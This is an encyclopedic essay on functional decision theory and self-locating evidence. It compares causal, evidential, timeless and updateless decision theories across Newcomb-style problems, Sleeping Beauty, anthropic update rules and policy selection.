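# Functional decision theory and self-locating evidence

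## Decision theories and beliefs about where one is

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function, and picks the output that would have the best results given everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory. Self-locating evidence is evidence about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like.

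Functional decision theory and self-locating evidence are related because an agent's decision procedure may run more than once. A copy of her may run it, a predictor may work through it, or she may run it herself on two days that she cannot tell apart. She then has to ask how likely she is to be in each of these situations and what her choice brings about in all of them. Philosophers mostly studied the two questions separately, using different puzzles for each.

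### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard puzzle about what a choice controls. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). The dollars stand for whatever the agent values.

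Robert Nozick brought Newcomb's problem to attention in 1969. He tried it on friends and students and reported, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, that almost everyone found the answer obvious but they split about evenly over what it was. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of the philosophers favoured taking one box and 39% favoured taking both. The split was less even among the 48 decision theorists, with 21% favouring one box and 73% both.

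Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected causal effects. The agent can no longer change what is in box B. If the probability that it is full is p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. She will usually find box B empty, because the predictor can follow the same argument and predict her choice. Causal theorists typically reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person's bad luck in meeting such a predictor does not show that she reasoned badly.

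Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them. If the agent one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, box B is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box.

A follower of FDT gets the same two figures by different reasoning. She reasons that the predictor used an accurate model of her decision function, so if the function outputs "one box", the prediction is very probably "one box" too. She does not treat her act as evidence of what the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too, though neither display causes the other. They call this relation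 subjunctive dependence. Two things are subjunctively dependent when both would differ if a single mathematical function had a different output.

EDT and FDT disagree when an action is correlated with something that doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Under standard EDT she abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Under some refined versions of EDT, she smokes here and two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.) Under both CDT and FDT she smokes. FDT treats the lesion as independent of her decision function's output because the lesion contains no model of her.

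The twin prisoner's dilemma makes the point more starkly. An agent and her twin, who reasons exactly as she does, choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's. The FDT agent cooperates because the same function determines both choices. Each run of the procedure, whether in the agent, a copy or a predictor, is an *instance* of it. The term needs some care with Newcomb's predictor, because Yudkowsky and Soares hold only that she has an accurate representation of the agent's function, not that she literally runs it.

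FDT requires asking what would follow if a function had a different output. Logic determines the output, so this means reasoning from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no satisfying general account of how to do that. They take as given, in each problem, what depends on the function's output. This is harmless in problems about twins and calculators, but less so when it is unclear who is computing what.

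### What the world is like and where one is in it

The other half of the subject starts from the fact that someone can know a great deal about the world and still not know who or where they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a detailed account of the building and still not know that he is Lingens, or that he is in aisle five on floor six. David Lewis imagined a purer case, in which two gods know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know this, but neither knows which of the two he is.

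Philosophers represent such beliefs with *centered worlds*, each of which is a possible world with a marked individual and time. What the two gods know leaves open only one possible world but two centered worlds, one centered on each god. If a god found out which one he was, he would rule out one of the centered worlds but learn nothing more about what the world is like.

Self-locating beliefs complicate conditionalization, the ordinary Bayesian rule of belief change, under which a person who learns E adopts the probabilities she already held conditional on E. Under that rule, a person who is certain of something stays certain of it. But someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should not stay certain of it all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs an amendment or a supplement for self-locating beliefs, and describes several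 incompatible proposals.

Much everyday uncertainty about one's position is easier to handle than this suggests. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, gives the example of someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. In any one possible world they wake at a single time, so the candidate times belong to different worlds, and they can base their credence (degree of belief) on what they know about how long people sleep. Adlam calls this superficial self-location. She calls self-location pure in the case of a man who takes himself to be Dr Evil and then learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of Dr Evil with the same experiences. Both men exist in the same world, and no physical process assigned him to one body or the other, so he has no objective probability on which to base his credence. The puzzles that matter for decision theory usually mix the two kinds.

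### Three rules for updating

An anthropic update is a change in one's probabilities for different possible worlds on learning that one is an observer with certain evidence. Write O for the evidence, n(O,w) for the number of observers in world w who have it, and n(w) for the number of all observers in w. By Bayes' theorem the new probability of w is proportional to its old probability times the likelihood of O in w. The rules in use disagree about that likelihood:

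- Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) it is proportional to n(O,w).
- Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), with all observers in the reference class, it is n(O,w)/n(w).
- Under minimal-reference-class SSA it is 1 if at least one observer in w has O, and 0 if none has.

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of SSA, quoted in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* piece on *Anthropic Bias*, a person should reason as if she were randomly selected from a set of observers, called the *reference class*. Bostrom later replaced observers with observer-moments, so that one person at two times counts twice. If the class contains only those who share one's evidence, the fraction with that evidence is always 1, so this minimal version of SSA only rules out worlds where nobody has it.

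*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) gives a derivation that shows how the rules differ. The probability that I have evidence O, given world w, is the probability that I exist in w times the probability that, if I do, I am one of the observers with O. If I am equally likely to be any observer in w, the second factor is n(O,w)/n(w), the number of observers in w with O divided by the number of all observers in w. If I was also bound to exist in any world that allowed for it, the first factor is 1, which gives SSA. If instead I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor is proportional to n(w), which cancels the denominator and gives SIA. A defender of the minimal rule denies that I am equally likely to be any observer, because I was never going to be anyone except the person I am.

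*SIA > SSA, part 1* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a case on which SIA and SSA agree. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person with a red jacket and nine with blue jackets. If it lands tails, he creates ten people with red jackets. You see that your jacket is red. The ratio of the likelihoods of heads and tails is 1 to 10 under SIA and 1/10 to 1 under SSA, so both lower the probability of heads to 1/11. Under the minimal rule it stays at 1/2, since both worlds contain someone in red. Carlsmith considers this a plain failure to learn, because you should have assigned heads a probability of 1/2 before looking at your jacket, and red was ten times as likely on tails.

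If nine chimpanzees in a jungle replace the nine people in blue, SIA still gives 1/11. SSA gives 1/11 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they do not. SSA does not specify whether they belong, which is known as the reference class problem.

### Sleeping Beauty

The rules differ most clearly in the Sleeping Beauty case, from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

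If each waking counts as an observer, one observer has Sleeping Beauty's evidence if the coin lands heads, and two have it if the coin lands tails. Because the coin is fair, her credence in heads is the likelihood of her evidence given heads, divided by the sum of its likelihoods given heads and given tails.

| Rule | Likelihoods on waking, heads : tails | Heads, on waking | Heads, on then learning it is Monday |
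|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 : 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, with only the wakings in the class | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Minimal-reference-class SSA | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last column comes from the same formulas. Heads and tails each include one Monday waking, which gives 1:1 under SIA and the minimal rule. Under SSA, the Monday waking is the only waking in the reference class on heads and one of two on tails, so the likelihoods are 1 and 1/2.

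SSA gives the halfer answer only when the reference class is kept small. If the class also includes k other observer-moments in each world, such as Beauty's on Sunday, her credence in heads on waking is (k + 2)/(3k + 4). This is 1/2 when k is 0 and 3/7 when k is 1, and it approaches 1/3 as k grows. "Halfing" is therefore only a rough label for SSA, though it fits the minimal rule exactly, as "thirding" fits SIA.

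Elga reached 1/3 without any of these rules. On waking, Beauty may be in the heads waking (H1), the first tails waking (T1) or the second (T2). If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should consider T1 and T2 equally likely, because they feel the same and belong to the same world. T1 and T2 are therefore equally probable before she learns this too. The researchers need the result only for Tuesday, so it should make no difference whether they toss the coin before or after Monday's waking. If they toss it after, and Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. So H1 and T1 are also equally probable, and each of the three has probability 1/3.

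David Lewis based the halfer case against this on a very simple argument. Beauty's credence on Sunday was 1/2, she knew that she would wake whatever happened, and she has now woken, so her credence should still be 1/2. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends this argument and accepts a credence of 2/3 for a Beauty who learns that it is Monday. Zhang objects to Elga's change of timing because a Beauty who knows that the toss is still to come has information that the original Beauty lacks. The reply is coherent, but its drawback is that the timing of the toss affects what Beauty should believe on Monday, even though it changes neither the number of wakings nor their chances.

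Thirders hold that Beauty learns something when she wakes. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who knows that Beauty will wake at least once. His credence in heads starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3 when he enters a lab and finds her awake. Halfers can answer that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, but she could not have found herself asleep. Another response is that the question is ambiguous. Zhang reports an example by Berry Groisman in which an experimenter puts one green ball in a box on heads and two red balls on tails. Over many rounds, a green ball goes in on half the tosses, but only a third of the balls taken out are green.

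Other philosophers trace the split to more basic commitments. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that halfing is more plausible if there are genuine norms on how beliefs at different times should relate, and that thirding follows if there are none. Peter Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, says that thirders give up or modify conditionalization, while halfers give up the principle that credence should match known chance. The dispute remains open, as *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes, though even Zhang calls 1/3 the dominant answer.

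### What each rule costs

Stuart Armstrong points out that in a universe where nobody has an exact duplicate, SIA is ordinary Bayesian updating on the fact that one exists, and an outside observer who heard of one's existence would make the same update. SIA also doesn't require choosing a wider reference class. The standard objection to it is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Two cosmological theories fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in our position as the other. Scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable. Carlsmith grants that this is a bad result but thinks SSA has worse ones.

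The best-known of those is the Doomsday Argument. Suppose that on ordinary evidence there is a 10% chance that humanity ends after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90% chance that it ends after 200 trillion. You learn your own birth rank, which is below 200 billion. Exactly one person has that rank in either world, so under SSA the likelihoods are 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion, and the probability of early extinction rises from 10% to about 99%. Under SIA the likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 10%. SSA has the advantages that it doesn't favour a world merely for having more people, and that it explains how we can learn from observation in a very large universe. If the universe is vast enough, then for any given experience, some black hole has probably emitted a brain that has it. Under SSA, an astronomer's data can still favour a theory on which such data are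 typical.

The minimal rule avoids both the Presumptuous Philosopher and Doomsday problems, and it doesn't require choosing a reference class. But if the candidate worlds are so vast that each contains somebody with my evidence, that evidence has likelihood 1 in all of them, and I can learn nothing from it about which world is actual. This is the red-jacket failure on a larger scale, and it seems at least as serious as the other two rules' problems.

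Some recent proposals seek a better tradeoff. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, derives both the 1/3 answer and the rejection of the Doomsday Argument from a single principle about how credence should follow known chances. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that someone with exactly one's memories exists by an SSA-style probability of being the one selected. They argue that the choice of reference class then doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but they leave the formal theory of reference classes to later work.

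Adlam rejects the search for a correct rule for assigning self-locating credences. She allows that reason may constrain how we spread credence over possible worlds. But she argues that we are free to choose how to divide a world's credence among observers in it who cannot tell which of them they are, as long as the credences obey the probability calculus. When such credences seem useful in betting, they only encode the bettor's goals. If Adlam is right, no self-locating credence is rationally required, and a decision theory that needs one as an input depends on something optional.

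### Before and after the observation

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act, or probabilities of acts, to each observation the agent might make. An agent who takes the *ex ante* view compares whole policies using the probabilities she held before observing anything, and the one with the highest expected utility is the ex ante optimal policy. An agent who takes the view after the observation compares the acts now open to her, using probabilities she has revised to reflect what she saw. DiGiovanni calls the first kind of agent updateless and the second updateful, and notes that an updateless follower of EDT will choose the same way whichever anthropic rule shapes her beliefs, because she never uses the revised probabilities to choose.

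The two views differ little in Newcomb's problem as described above, since the agent sees nothing that bears on what is in box B. They differ more in Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, Beauty can plan what to do on waking, using a probability of 1/2 for heads and the knowledge that she will carry out the plan once on heads and twice on tails. After waking, her probability for heads depends on her update rule. She must also decide which wakings her choice covers. On a causal theory, it determines what she does at the present waking. On FDT, it determines what she does at every waking where the same procedure runs on the same evidence, and on EDT, it is nearly conclusive evidence of what she does at the other wakings.

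Someone choosing after waking therefore needs both a probability for where they are and an account of what their choice controls, and the two must fit together. The rules for assigning the probability came from arguments about coins and cosmology, while the theories of what a choice controls came from arguments about predictors and twins. Both depend on the number of instances. Beauty's second waking on tails can lead her to assign tails a higher probability, and it can also make more depend on her choice if the coin landed tails. Neither the rule for probabilities nor the decision theory, taken alone, prevents her from counting the second waking in both ways.

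## How functional decision theory responds to an observation

Whether a follower of FDT can count Beauty's second waking in both ways depends on whether she revises her probabilities before she chooses, as followers of CDT and EDT do. Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT omits this revision. Other passages in their paper seem to include it, and FDT's two forerunners differed on whether to make it.

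### The equation

Yudkowsky and Soares define each theory by the quantity that its followers maximize. An agent has a probability distribution P and has observed x. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | ...) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. OBS and ACT are variables for what she observes and what she does, and G is a graph of which variables depend on which. The definitions are then:

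- EDT(P, x) is the act a with the highest E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a).
- CDT(P, G, x) is the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).
- FDT(P, G, x) is the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(ACT = a), an agent sets ACT to a in her model, recomputes every variable downstream of ACT in the graph, and leaves the others unchanged.

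FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of its own definition. On the left it is the act the agent chooses, and on the right it names a variable in her model for the output of her decision function on the inputs P, G and x. This self-reference is not a problem, because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, just as she can have one for 6,288 + 1,048 before she does the sum.

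The CDT agent sets her act, while the FDT agent sets the output of her function. They also use the observation x differently. The CDT agent conditions on OBS = x, which discards every possibility in which she observes something else. The FDT agent discards no possibilities and uses her observation only to select which variable to set. If she sees x, she sets FDT(P, G, x), and if she sees y, she sets FDT(P, G, y). In both cases she works out the consequences using the same P. Since P and G are fixed within a problem, FDT(P, G, x) can be shortened to FDT(x).

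An agent like this still responds sensibly to ordinary evidence. Suppose she sees rain and wonders whether to take an umbrella. FDT(rain) controls what she does only where she sees rain, so setting it to "take the umbrella" keeps her dry on rainy days and changes nothing on dry ones. She takes the umbrella, as she would have if she had conditioned on the rain. In general, the quantity she maximizes splits into two parts:

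E(V | do(FDT(x) = a)) = Pₐ(x) × Eₐ(V | x) + Pₐ(not x) × Eₐ(V | not x)

The subscript marks probabilities and expectations that she calculates after setting FDT(x) to a. If neither her probability of observing x nor what she gets when she doesn't observe it depends on a, then only Eₐ(V | x) varies between acts, and she chooses exactly as if she had conditioned on x. Predictors and copies can each create either kind of dependence, and conditioning on x can then change her choice.

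### A full box and an imagined empty one

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the Transparent Newcomb problem, which they take from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave behind the $1,000 in box A. Suppose the agent sees both boxes full.

Followers of CDT and EDT who see that box B is full condition on that observation (OBS = full). Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so they take both. The predictor can foresee this, so almost all followers of CDT and EDT find box B empty.

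The FDT agent's model contains two variables, FDT(full) and FDT(empty), for the outputs of her decision function when she sees box B full or empty. The prediction matches FDT(full) 99% of the time. The prediction determines what is in box B and therefore what she sees, which determines which variable controls her act. Once she has seen that box B is full, she sets FDT(full). The probability that she takes both boxes on seeing box B empty is q.

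| Output she sets for FDT(full) | Prediction correct (0.99) | Prediction wrong (0.01) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box B full, she takes it: $1,000,000 | Box B empty, FDT(empty) controls her act: q × $1,000 | $990,000 + 0.01q × $1,000 |
| Two-box | Box B empty, FDT(empty) controls her act: q × $1,000 | Box B full, she takes both: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + $990q |

(Yudkowsky and Soares print "$110,00" where the last sum should have $10,010.) Whatever q is, one-boxing is worth at least $990,000 and two-boxing at most $11,000, so she takes one box and leaves the visible $1,000.

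When an agent who sees $1,000,000 in box B works out what would happen if she took both boxes, she mostly considers a situation in which box B is empty. She is asking what would follow if her function output "two-box" on seeing a full box, and the contents of the box depend on that output. An agent whose function had that output would usually see an empty box, in which case the output would not determine her action. Yudkowsky and Soares treat these hypotheticals as tools that an agent builds from her beliefs, not as beliefs themselves. She can therefore be certain that the box is full and still use a hypothetical in which it is probably empty.

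Many philosophers find this perverse. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice here because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He accepts that most people who choose rationally will leave with $1,000 and that almost all one-boxers will leave with $1,000,000. The two sides agree about these outcomes but disagree about whether an agent who can see what a box contains should treat its contents as varying between her options.

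Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a problem from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and she values survival at the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. Followers of CDT and EDT would see nothing to gain by paying after they arrived, and the driver can tell this in advance, so they are usually left in the desert. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the full box, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people respond differently because the money is visible in the box problem, while refusing to pay the driver has moral overtones of betraying a rescuer. Intuition therefore supports FDT in one version and opposes it in the other, which makes it a poor guide to either.

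The imagined change of observation can also benefit the agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict an artificial agent perfectly from its source code. He has a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus and send a message demanding payment only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that follows CDT pays once the message arrives, since $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that follows the FDT equation compares the outputs it could give on receiving the message. If the output is "pay", the message comes and the agent loses $100 million, but if it is "refuse", the message almost certainly never comes. The agent therefore refuses, so the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

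### Has she already updated?

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say that their FDT agent does not react to observations by conditioning. But the general expected utility formula they apply to all three theories includes the observation history, x, and they allow an agent's world-model to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". The expression they set up for the full box also contains OBS = full.

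That last term must be a leftover. If the agent conditioned on a full box after setting her output, she would get $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, so she would take both boxes. The figures Yudkowsky and Soares derive include cases in which box B is empty, so they can't come from the expression as displayed. The general formula doesn't settle the matter either, because an agent can let x select a variable without conditioning on it. The remark about the world-model is harder to set aside.

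In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) give an equation that contains no observation. Their agent sets a variable fdt(P, G), although they also describe hypotheses about what would happen if her algorithm produced a given output on a given input. In a footnote, they mention "a few more important differences" between CDT and their favoured version of FDT, and refer the reader to Wei Dai's work.

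One of their examples shows how easy it is to mix the two readings. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay if she gets the letter, or there are termites and she won't. The letter arrives. A follower of EDT pays, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she has them.

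The FDT agent refuses to pay. She reasons that her output might affect whether the letter comes but cannot affect whether she has termites. She then calculates that paying would cost her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if there are termites, and $1,000 instead of nothing if there are none. The $1,001,000 figure makes sense only if she holds the letter's arrival fixed, because an agent who pays never receives the letter when she has termites, and so loses only the $1,000,000. If the letter's arrival is not held fixed and t is the prior probability of termites, a policy of paying costs t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and a policy of refusing costs t × $1,000,000. Refusing is better on both calculations, which is probably why switching from one to the other causes no obvious problem.

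### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Soares and Levinstein call FDT a generalization of Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). This doesn't settle whether an FDT agent conditions on what she observes, because a TDT agent conditions on at least some of her observations and a UDT agent conditions on none.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky summarized TDT as the advice to choose as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent conditions on the starting conditions of her computation and recalculates everything that descends from its output. If a gene makes people want to smoke, her desire to smoke is among the starting conditions. She already knows from this desire that she has the gene, so smoking would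 be no further evidence of it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's act descends from the output of her computation, so she recalculates it for each option and takes one box.

Dai set out UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* the same year, because Yudkowsky had not yet published the details of TDT. Dai's agent is a program S that has access to its own source code and receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. It has a list of programs that might describe the universe, each of which may call S at various points. For each possible output Y, it works out how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It doesn't first eliminate the programs that conflict with X. The agent can ignore a program that never calls S on input X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return, because the choice makes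 no difference there.

Dai gave an example in which this reproduces Bayesian learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability for red, and it earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. After any history of draws, its best output is the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Someone who conditioned on each draw would state the same probabilities.

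TDT and UDT recommend different actions in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000 provided that it predicts she would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, she starts with $100. The coin has landed heads, and she must decide whether to pay.

A follower of UDT uses the probabilities from before the coin toss to evaluate the output "pay" on the input "heads". If Omega predicts perfectly, paying gives her 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing gives her $100 however the coin lands, so she pays. She also pays if Omega is much less accurate, as long as paying raises the probability that Omega predicts she pays by more than one percentage point.

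A follower of TDT refuses to pay. The coin's result does not depend on the output of her computation, so after seeing heads she holds it fixed, and paying leaves her with nothing instead of $100. *Timeless Decision Theory* attributes her refusal to updating on observations before calculating expected utility. She would still take one box in Transparent Newcomb, because the contents of box B do depend on her output. She considers how her output affects what she observes, but not its effects in a world where the coin landed the other way.

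Transparent Newcomb therefore cannot show whether FDT is closer to TDT or to UDT, but counterfactual mugging can. If the FDT agent uses the printed equation with a P from before the toss, she sets FDT(heads) to "pay". If she has already updated P on the result of the toss, she refuses. The equation specifies how she treats x, but not which of the things she has learned belong in x and which she has already used to update P.

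Agents that follow other theories also give different answers depending on when they are asked. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent would commit to paying if asked before the toss, but would refuse if asked after seeing heads. A CDT agent would commit only if Omega had not yet scanned her to make its prediction, because after the scan her commitment can't causally affect what Omega does.

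These comparisons assume that the agent is sure she is facing the real request for money. Abram Demski, who has worked on such theories, considers TDT and UDT about equally capable if the TDT agent also reasons anthropically. Otherwise he considers UDT strictly more capable, because the TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent who thinks she might be in Omega's simulation has a reason to pay even after seeing heads, and *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT can reach UDT's answer in the same way. If Demski is right, judging whether an agent should update also requires asking what she believes about where she is.

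### Two copies who learn different roles

Observations also affect which acts an agent's choice determines. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both twins have the same information, so one variable in the FDT agent's model determines both acts. If each twin learns something different, the model has two variables, and the agent sets only one of them.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) turns this into an objection. Someone copies a deterministic agent and makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, after randomly making one the guard and the other the inmate. Each copy learns its own role, and they cannot communicate. The guard always gets one unit more than the inmate would in the same position:

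| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

An agent who finds that she is the guard sets FDT(guard), while the inmate's act depends on FDT(inmate). One function can output "defect" on one input and "cooperate" on another without contradiction, so neither variable depends on the other. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as independent of hers. She defects because this gives her 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons the same way, so the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1. Two agents who cooperated in either role would have received 4 and 3.

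Even if both outputs come from the same reasoning, adding a shared computation upstream of FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate) to the graph doesn't help as long as the agent sets FDT(guard) directly. The do operator cuts the arrows that lead into the variable she sets, so a change in FDT(guard) can't reach FDT(inmate) through the shared computation.

If she conditioned on her act instead, she would keep the connection. Suppose she gives probability α to the inmate's cooperating if she cooperates, and β if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 8α − 4 to her and defecting is worth 6β, so with β at 0.1 she cooperates when α is above 0.575. This is a reason to prefer the evidential route that some relatives of FDT take. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Dai says he declined to co-author the FDT paper because it relies on logical counterfactuals, which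 he thinks may be unnecessary if conditional probabilities like EDT's are enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops an evidential framework for learning agents, which condition their predictions on their own acts. Because these agents take others to resemble them in function, they treat their own acts as evidence of what the others will do. But the strength of the connection then depends on the agent's beliefs about herself, and a guard who thought her two outputs were unrelated would still defect.

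*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* assumes that the FDT agent does not update, and attributes the guard's defection to the separate variables for FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate). But separate variables alone do not make the guard defect. An agent who used her probabilities from before the roles were assigned would consider it equally likely that she is the guard, or that she is the inmate and her twin is the guard, acting on FDT(guard). She would therefore average the guard's and inmate's payoffs. If FDT(inmate) is "cooperate", setting FDT(guard) to "cooperate" gives an average of 3.5 and setting it to "defect" gives 0.5. If FDT(inmate) is "defect", the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperating is better in both cases, even though she sets only one variable and treats the other as independent. The guard defects only if she counts the guard's payoff alone, which means that she has updated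 on her role.

So learning her role narrows what the agent controls from both acts to one. If she conditions on her role, she also loses her reason to care how that act affects the inmate. She defects only if both changes occur. A separate difficulty is deciding how different two inputs must be before the copies count as running different computations, and the guard and the inmate are an easy case.

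### Choosing a whole policy

A commenter on the post about the guard and the inmate pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares had already mentioned a remedy in a footnote. Agents in their preferred version of FDT choose among policies rather than acts, which they say matters in some dilemmas with several agents but not in those the paper discusses. Such an agent would set a variable for her whole policy, upstream of FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate). The post's author accepted the repair but was disappointed that the paper's equation didn't include it.

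She calculates each policy's expected payoff using the probabilities from before the roles are known. Cooperating in both roles gives 3.5, cooperating in only one gives 0.5, and defecting in both gives −0.5. She picks the first policy and, as a guard, cooperates. This works only if she uses those earlier probabilities. A guard who compared policies by the guard's payoff would prefer the one on which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates, since it gives her 6. An inmate who compared them by the inmate's payoff would prefer the reverse, and both would defect.

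Dai had made the same change to UDT by 2010. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) states both versions precisely. In the original, UDT 1.0, the agent receives an input X and calculates the expected utility of each output Y, using the probability that each possible run of the world programs would have if the agent returned Y on X. It returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the revised version, UDT 1.1, the agent calculates the expected utility of each complete mapping from inputs to outputs, using the probability that each run would have if the agent implemented that mapping. It chooses the best mapping before looking at X, then returns the output that mapping assigns to X.

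*Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example where this matters. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay the chosen amount only if the two choices match. Suppose an agent using UDT 1.0 sees heads and gives probability r to its choosing $10 on tails. If it treats the two choices as independent, choosing $10 is worth $10r and choosing $20 is worth $20(1 − r), so it chooses $10 whenever r is above 2/3. An agent using UDT 1.1 evaluates its choices for heads and tails together. Choosing $20 on both pays $20, choosing $10 on both pays $10 and a mixture pays nothing, so it chooses $20 whatever it expected to choose on tails.

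Ignoring observations in one's beliefs and choosing whole policies therefore address different problems. The results below all assume that the agent cares only about her own payoff and that, when she picks a single act, she treats her outputs on other observations as independent of that act.

| How the agent chooses | Counterfactual mugging, after heads | Guard and inmate | $10 or $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
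| Conditions, then picks an act | Refuses | Defects | May settle for $10 |
| Conditions, then picks a policy | Refuses | Defects | Chooses $20 |
| Uses prior probabilities, picks an act | Pays | Cooperates | May settle for $10 |
| Uses prior probabilities, picks a policy | Pays | Cooperates | Chooses $20 |

The printed equation for FDT belongs in the third row if P is a prior, and in the first if the agent has already updated P on everything she knows. The preferred version in the footnote belongs in the fourth row if it also uses a prior. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent acts as she would have ideally precommitted to act, and only an agent who uses the fourth row's method does so in all three problems. That method also takes the most work. An agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations must compare 1,024 policies, whereas she would compare only two outputs if she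 considered just the observation she made.

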